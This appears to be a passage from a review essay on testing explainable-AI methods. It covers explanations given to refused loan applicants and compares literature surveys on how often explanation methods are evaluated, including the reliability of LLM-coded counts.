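The woman needs different information depending on how she wants to act on the reason. If the bank's records are out of date and she owes nothing, she needs the value the bank recorded so that she can correct it. If she accepts the decision and wants to qualify next year, she needs to know how far short she fell. If she wants to argue that the bank should not have used some fact about her, she needs to know every factor that counted, including those she can't change.

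The American rules are more useful to an applicant who wants to object to a decision than to one who wants to qualify. A lender can give "insufficient income" as a reason without saying that €14,000 more would have been enough. The kind of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested would supply this figure, but on its own it might leave out a factor that no realistic change could overcome.

Researchers mostly study explanations as advice, and their measures can undervalue explanations with other uses. For example, an explanation might reveal that a bank used a woman's sex in rejecting her application. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley's measure for rejected applicants would score it zero because she can't act on it, although her lawyer would find it the most useful explanation.

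Advice that is correct about the model can still fail when the applicant follows it. She could raise her income to €44,000 by changing employers, but her years in her current job would reset to zero, and the bank would refuse her because she would have only 480 points. At a new employer she would need €48,000. Waiting until she had nine years in her present job would work only if the bank kept the same formula for seven years. A test of advice should therefore change every input that the action would change, and lenders should say how long the advice will remain valid.

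If the bank uses a neural network, it can't rely on SHAP scores to predict even whether a change will raise or lower a customer's score, as the tests by Bilodeau and colleagues showed. A bank that bases its advice on SHAP scores without rerunning the network could tell customers to do something that makes no difference or lowers their score.

None of these studies followed real applicants to see whether an explanation helped them get a loan or win an appeal. A trial of contestability could adapt the design of the planted-fault trials. Researchers would put an error, such as a repaid debt listed as still owed, into half of a set of loan files, and give each participant the applicant's true circumstances and the bank's decision. Some participants would also receive an explanation. The researchers would count how many wrong refusals each group appealed successfully, and how many sound refusals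 it appealed unsuccessfully. An explanation that encouraged everyone to appeal, or persuaded everyone to give up, would do badly on one of these counts.

### Should explanations justify at all?

Biecek and Samek (2024) argue in *Explain to Question not to Justify* that the field has given too much attention to people like the loan applicant. They divide its work into two cultures, BLUE and RED. BLUE explanations are for customers and patients, and serve trust, ethics and legal duties. RED explanations are for the people who build and audit models, and help them find faults or learn from the data. The names also allude to computer security, where a blue team defends a system and a red team attacks it.

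Biecek and Samek object partly on practical grounds. They argue that SHAP and LIME are hard to understand without technical knowledge, and that not every customer wants to decipher an explanation. Yet reviewers often ask for user studies before accepting a new method, even if only developers will see its output, which they say makes it difficult to publish advanced methods for finding faults. They judge that recent surveys of the field are mostly written from the BLUE point of view.

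They also object to the aim of making people trust a model. A developer who expects the model to be wrong will look for cases where it fails, but a company that wants its customers to accept a decision has little reason to show them those cases. Repairing a fault in a credit model can prevent thousands of bad refusals, while an explanation helps one applicant at a time, if she has the time and confidence to use it.

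The paper's argument is milder than its title. It calls for methods for questioning models "besides" those for justifying decisions, and its description of the BLUE culture includes both a citizen who wants to challenge a decision and one who wants to accept it.

But better tools for developers would not help that citizen. She has to live with the refusal, while the bank's engineers may never look at her case. They may also be content with a model that is right 95% of the time, even if she is in the other 5%. The Court of Justice gives her a right to an explanation because she can't effectively state her view or contest the decision without understanding why the machine made it.

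The ruling also does not fit Biecek and Samek's division between RED explanations, which should be faithful to the model, and BLUE ones, which should be simple and easy to understand. European law requires both qualities in the same explanation. An applicant who contests a refusal is questioning the model with fewer tools than a developer and more at stake, so she needs a faithful explanation at least as much.

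Biecek and Samek are right that an explanation meant to reassure people deserves suspicion. That is a reason to test the explanations customers receive as severely as those developers use. If a bank's engineers already look for faults by changing one fact at a time, they can make the same changes to a refused application and send the applicant the results.

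## Surveys of the literature: how often each kind of test is used

Several teams have counted how often researchers test the explanations in their own papers, and the answers range from almost never to more than half the time. Much of that range comes from how the teams counted, so a figure means little unless the reader knows which papers a team looked at, who read them and what counted as a test.

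### Papers that introduce a method

Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers from twelve large computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words such as "explain" and "interpret". They found 606 papers and removed workshop papers, tutorials and work that did not explain a machine learning model. That left 361, of which 312 introduced a new explanation method. They read the main text of each paper but not the appendices.

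Of the 312 papers, 33% relied on anecdotal checks alone, while 58% included a quantitative test and 22% included a user study. At least 13% of the papers must have included both. Only 23% of the user studies tested the explanations with domain experts in a real application, so only about 5% of all the papers did this.

Two earlier counts were much lower. Adadi and Berrada reported in 2018 that 5% of the papers they analysed had evaluated an interpretable method and quantified its relevance. Nunes and Jannach found that 21% of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 included any evaluation beyond toy examples. Nauta and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the field is maturing, though they admit that their choice of conferences may have raised their figures. Their year-by-year results are better evidence of change, because the same team applied the same rules throughout. Over those years, quantitative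 tests became slightly more common and purely anecdotal papers less common, while user studies stayed at about 20%.

Moshkovitz and colleagues collected 617 more recent papers on explainability from three machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from Google, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. They give the period as 2023 and 2024, though their table also includes ICLR 2025. In 56% of the papers, the authors claimed to have tested faithfulness, and in 11% they claimed to have run a user study. A new method was the main contribution of 77% of the papers, but only 11% gave a formal definition of explainability or interpretability.

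The 56% is close to Nauta's 58%, but the two figures measure different things. Nauta's covers quantitative tests of any property, including the size of an explanation. The later figure covers only tests of faithfulness, but it relies on how each paper describes its own test. If a team compared its maps with radiologists' outlines and called the result faithfulness, Gemini could reasonably have answered yes.

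### Papers that use a method

Researchers who apply existing methods such as SHAP or Grad-CAM seem to test their explanations less often than researchers who invent new methods. In remote sensing, over 90% of studies checked their explanations only anecdotally.

Medical ultrasound is similar. Shi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound*, classified 387 studies published up to July 2026, nearly half of which used SHAP. In 72.4% of the studies, the reviewers found an explanation but identified no evaluation of it, and in another 23.3% they could find neither a distinct explanation nor an evaluation. Of the remaining 17 studies, ten had asked experts or image readers to assess the explanations, four had run a quantitative test and three had measured clinical usefulness. By contrast, 62 studies had tested the model's predictions on data from another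 source, so researchers in the field can run demanding tests but have mostly run them on predictions.

Validation appears to be much more common in cancer imaging, but it rarely involves quantitative metrics. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found that 193 (52%) reported some validation of the explanations. Usually this meant asking clinicians whether the explanations made sense. Ten studies used quantitative metrics, or 5.2% of the 193 and 2.7% of all 371.

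The 2.7% could be too low or too high. Another 74 studies combined several kinds of validation, often expert opinion with a quantitative measure, so the true share could be as high as 23%. But Fotopoulos and colleagues note that the metrics were mostly ones such as AUC, which score the model's predictions and not its explanations. If so, the share of studies with a relevant score could be close to zero.

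The two reviews both cover ultrasound, where their findings seem to contradict each other. Fotopoulos and colleagues report that 72.2% of their ultrasound studies validated the explanations, while Shi and colleagues found an evaluation in 4.4%. The difference in scope can hardly explain a gap this large, although one review covers only cancer and the other covers everything from thyroids to fetal hearts. The coding rules probably explain more of it. Shi and colleagues worked mainly from titles, abstracts and other indexed fields, opened the full text only when they couldn't classify a study from those, and required an explicit evaluation procedure. Fotopoulos and colleagues read full texts and counted feedback on usability even when the researchers didn't call it validation.

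If a paper's discussion section mentioned that two radiologists looked at the heatmaps and found them sensible, the first review would probably have classed the paper as unevaluated and the second as validated. The 72.2% figure may also be a simple error, because Fotopoulos and colleagues list 63 ultrasound studies, and no whole number of studies out of 63 gives that percentage.

### What practitioners check

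Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked 34 people who had used explanation methods on trained models how they had checked the results. About 71% of them worked in universities, so this is mostly a survey of researchers. Respondents could give more than one answer.

| How they evaluated correctness | People (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Compared the explanations with expert knowledge | 15 |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 13 |
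| Used a quantitative metric | 12 |
| Ran a user study | 4 |
| Did not check, but expected them to be correct because they fitted expectations | 5 |
| Did not check, and were not sure | 3 |

Fifteen people said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. When asked why they had chosen a method, 18 said it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 said it was popular, and 10 said it had rigorous research behind it.

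Even so, 26 of the 34 said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. This is weak evidence that the explanations were right, since a wrong explanation can also feel helpful. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who liked explanations may have been more willing to answer. They also cite earlier work by Kaur and colleagues, in which data scientists were enthusiastic about tools they misunderstood.

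Twenty respondents wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 to increase trust, 18 to debug or improve a model, and only 3 to comply with regulations. The most popular check, comparison with expert knowledge, measures plausibility, which is little help in debugging a model. However, the published percentages do not link respondents' goals to their checks, and they are rough because the sample is small. For example, the 12 who used a metric are 35% of the sample, with a 95% interval of about 20% to 54%.

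### Why estimates of user studies run from 0.7% to 22%

The lowest estimate comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers in the Scopus database with terms for explainable AI in the title or abstract. They then read the 253 whose title or abstract also included a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". In 128 of these, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, the researchers had tested the explanations on people.

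Nobody read the other 18,001 papers, so 128 is a minimum. The search also looked only for "human" or "user" just before words such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". "Study" was not one of those words, so an abstract that described "a user study with 40 participants" would not have matched. Suh and colleagues reply that even if their search were wrong by a factor of ten, the figure would be only 7%. User studies would still be rare at that rate, but 7% is much closer to the other estimates than to 0.7%.

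| Estimate | Papers in the denominator | How the team identified user studies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (Suh and colleagues) | Any paper in Scopus with terms for explainable AI in its title or abstract, over about a decade | Searched titles and abstracts for phrases, then read the matches |
| 11% (Moshkovitz and colleagues) | Papers on explainability at three machine learning conferences, mostly 2023 and 2024 | Asked a language model whether the authors claimed one |
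| 22% (Nauta and colleagues) | Papers that introduce a method at twelve conferences, 2014 to 2020 | Read the main text |

A single body of literature could produce figures as far apart as these. Suppose a field has 1,000 papers. Of these, 300 introduce a method, and 60 of those include a user study. The other 700 apply an existing method, and 14 of those include a user study. User studies then appear in 20% of the papers that introduce a method and 7.4% of all papers. A search of abstracts that detects one in ten of these studies would find about 7, or 0.7% of all papers.

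The drop from 22% to 11% may reflect a decline over time, but the two surveys cannot establish one because they covered different conferences. Nauta's twelve included conferences on language, computer vision and web search. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied their questions to papers from a 2025 vision conference and a 2025 language conference, about 19% and 20% claimed a user study, close to Nauta's 22%. Those shares rest on few papers, since the published decimals fit 5 papers out of 26 and 11 out of 56. Moshkovitz and colleagues also say that user studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, which they left out.

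All three estimates also include poor studies. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many used college students to test tools meant for doctors, pilots or security experts, and some had only two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether an explanation was explainable, or which of two explanations was better when one contained obvious mistakes. So the share of papers whose user study could show a benefit must be lower than the share with any user study.

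### Counting what depends on the explanation

The counts so far do not show how much each paper depends on its untested explanations being true. Barez and colleagues examined this in 1,000 papers on the written reasoning of language models, dating from April 2024 to June 2025. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort the papers into five levels, based on which of a paper's claims would become false if someone proved that written reasoning does not reflect the model's computation.

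In 18.6% of the papers, part of the method would fail, for instance because the researchers diagnosed a model's errors by reading its reasoning. In another 3.1%, an argument about safety or deployment would fail, bringing the share of papers that depended on the reasoning to 21.7%. A further 15.2% presented the reasoning to readers as an explanation but did not otherwise rely on it. Among high-stakes fields, dependence was more common in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous robotics (14 of 37), while law and finance were close to the overall rate (3 of 13).

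Some of the researchers may have checked the reasoning they relied on, so this count measures reliance rather than missing tests. GPT-4o was also instructed to record whether each paper had tested faithfulness empirically. Comparing its answers with the five levels would show how many papers depend on untested reasoning.

### How far to trust the coding

Moshkovitz and colleagues checked Gemini's answers by answering 25 randomly chosen pairs of a paper and a question by hand. They agreed with Gemini on 22, or 88%. Because the sample is so small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 69% to 97%. There were 20 questions, so each was checked about once on average, and the check gives almost no evidence of how well Gemini recognises a user study in particular.

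Agreement of 88% is also less impressive because, for many of the questions, one answer is much more common than the other. If the survey's percentages are roughly correct, someone who read nothing and always gave the more common answer would be right about 78% of the time.

Errors matter most for rare categories. Let p be the true share of papers with a certain kind of test, s the chance that the coder recognises the test when it is there, and e the chance that the coder reports one that is not there. Then

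reported share = p × s + (1 − p) × e.

Suppose s is 0.88 and e is 0.12. A reported 56% would imply a true share of (0.56 − 0.12) / 0.76, or about 58%, so the figure for faithfulness tests would be nearly right. But if no paper had a user study, the coder would still report 12%, which is more than the 11% in the survey. The real error rate for user studies is probably much lower, since authors who recruit participants usually say so plainly, but the check of 25 answers cannot confirm that. The close agreement between conferences, which all had figures between 9% and 11%, cannot confirm it either, because one coder may make the same mistakes for every conference.

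A better check would not take long. Someone could read all of the papers marked yes for user studies, about 68, and a random 59 of those marked no. If none of the 59 had a user study, then probably fewer than 5% of all the papers marked no have one.

Barez and colleagues checked 100 of their 1,000 papers by hand without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The hand labels were within one level of GPT-4o's for 80% of the papers. GPT-4o put 10 papers in the top two levels that the human annotator did not. A random sample of 100 should include about 22 papers that GPT-4o put in those levels, so nearly half of the 21.7% could be false positives, partly offset by any papers that GPT-4o missed. Most of the disputed papers used written reasoning inside their method without claiming that it explained anything. Whether such papers depend on faithful reasoning is debatable, so the boundary of the top two levels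 is uncertain.

Human coders do not remove the problem. In the ultrasound review, two people independently screened every record, but the team did not keep their original decisions in a form that would show how often they agreed. In the cancer review, three people divided the full texts between them and a fourth checked samples of 10. Suh and colleagues used the most careful method of the three reviews, with three people scoring every paper they read, but they read only 1.4% of their collection.

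### What a large quantitative share can hide

About 181 of the 312 papers (58%) in Nauta and colleagues' sample included a quantitative test. Even if the papers were coded perfectly, that percentage doesn't show what the tests measured. Of the papers with a quantitative test, 73 measured exactly one of the twelve properties on the survey's list, often coherence, meaning agreement with what people already know or believe.

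Nauta and colleagues also list which papers used each test, covering all 361 papers, including those that did not introduce a method. The following counts come from the references in their list.

| Test | What it compares the explanation with | Papers (of 361) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with domain knowledge | What experts expect | 62 |
| Deletion, of single inputs or in order of importance | The model's output on altered inputs | 40 |
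| Agreement of a substitute model | The model's output on the same inputs | 24 |
| Synthetic data made from a chosen rule | A known answer | 18 |
| A model simple enough to read | A known answer | 7 |

Only 25 papers, or 7%, compared explanations with an answer that the researchers knew in advance. Sixty-two papers measured agreement with domain knowledge. Of these, 48 do not appear under any test of correctness but still count towards the total of papers with a quantitative test.

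Nauta and colleagues' survey also excludes studies that use explanations to find out whether a model is biased or has overfitted its data, because these studies do not evaluate the explanations. That rule is reasonable for a catalogue of scores, but it means the survey's percentages do not measure how often explanations have succeeded or failed at finding faults, which is what someone who wants to control a model most needs to know.

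### What a count should record

A survey of missing ground truth would need to record at least three things about each paper: the purpose of the explanation, the standard the researchers compared it with, and whether that comparison suits the purpose. The purpose should come from the researchers' conclusions rather than the motive in their introduction, since the two can differ, as they did in the study of farm payments. The table lists these three entries for studies from earlier sections.

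| Study | Purpose | Compared with | Does the comparison suit the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerekci's scores for maps of breast cancer | Control | Boxes drawn by radiologists | No, because the network may use tissue outside the boxes |
| DeGrave's swapped markers on chest X-rays | Control | The model's output on altered images | Yes |
| Holland's features from scans and reports | Discovery | Later diagnoses of new patients | Yes for predicting disease, no for finding its causes |
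| Beker's maps of false alarms near volcanoes | Control and improvement | Nothing, beyond the researchers' judgement | No |

Under the usual categories, the first three studies would all count as quantitative. The extra entries distinguish the one study among them that cannot show what its purpose requires.

Coders would also need a way to record borrowed evidence. A hydrologist who uses SHAP may run no test but cite someone else's. That citation deserves some credit if the earlier test used a similar model and similar data, but very little if the data were unrelated, such as photographs of birds. The form should also include the question that Barez and colleagues put to GPT-4o, so that a decorative heatmap does not count the same as one that supports the main conclusion. "No test" should be recorded separately from "no test mentioned in the abstract", a distinction the ultrasound review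 could not always make.

With these entries, a survey could report a share for each purpose. Suppose 116 of 200 papers (58%, as in Nauta's sample) include a quantitative test, but only 3 of the 60 papers that aim at discovery (5%) checked their finding on new data. The second figure is the one that matters to a scientist.

The other 57 discoveries might still be right. To estimate how many are wrong, someone would have to run the missing tests on a random sample of the untested papers, using the original models or at least the code. In cancer imaging, Fotopoulos and colleagues found that 65 of the 371 studies had shared any code. Researchers who share their code may also be more careful, so a sample from those 65 would probably make the untested explanations look better than they are.
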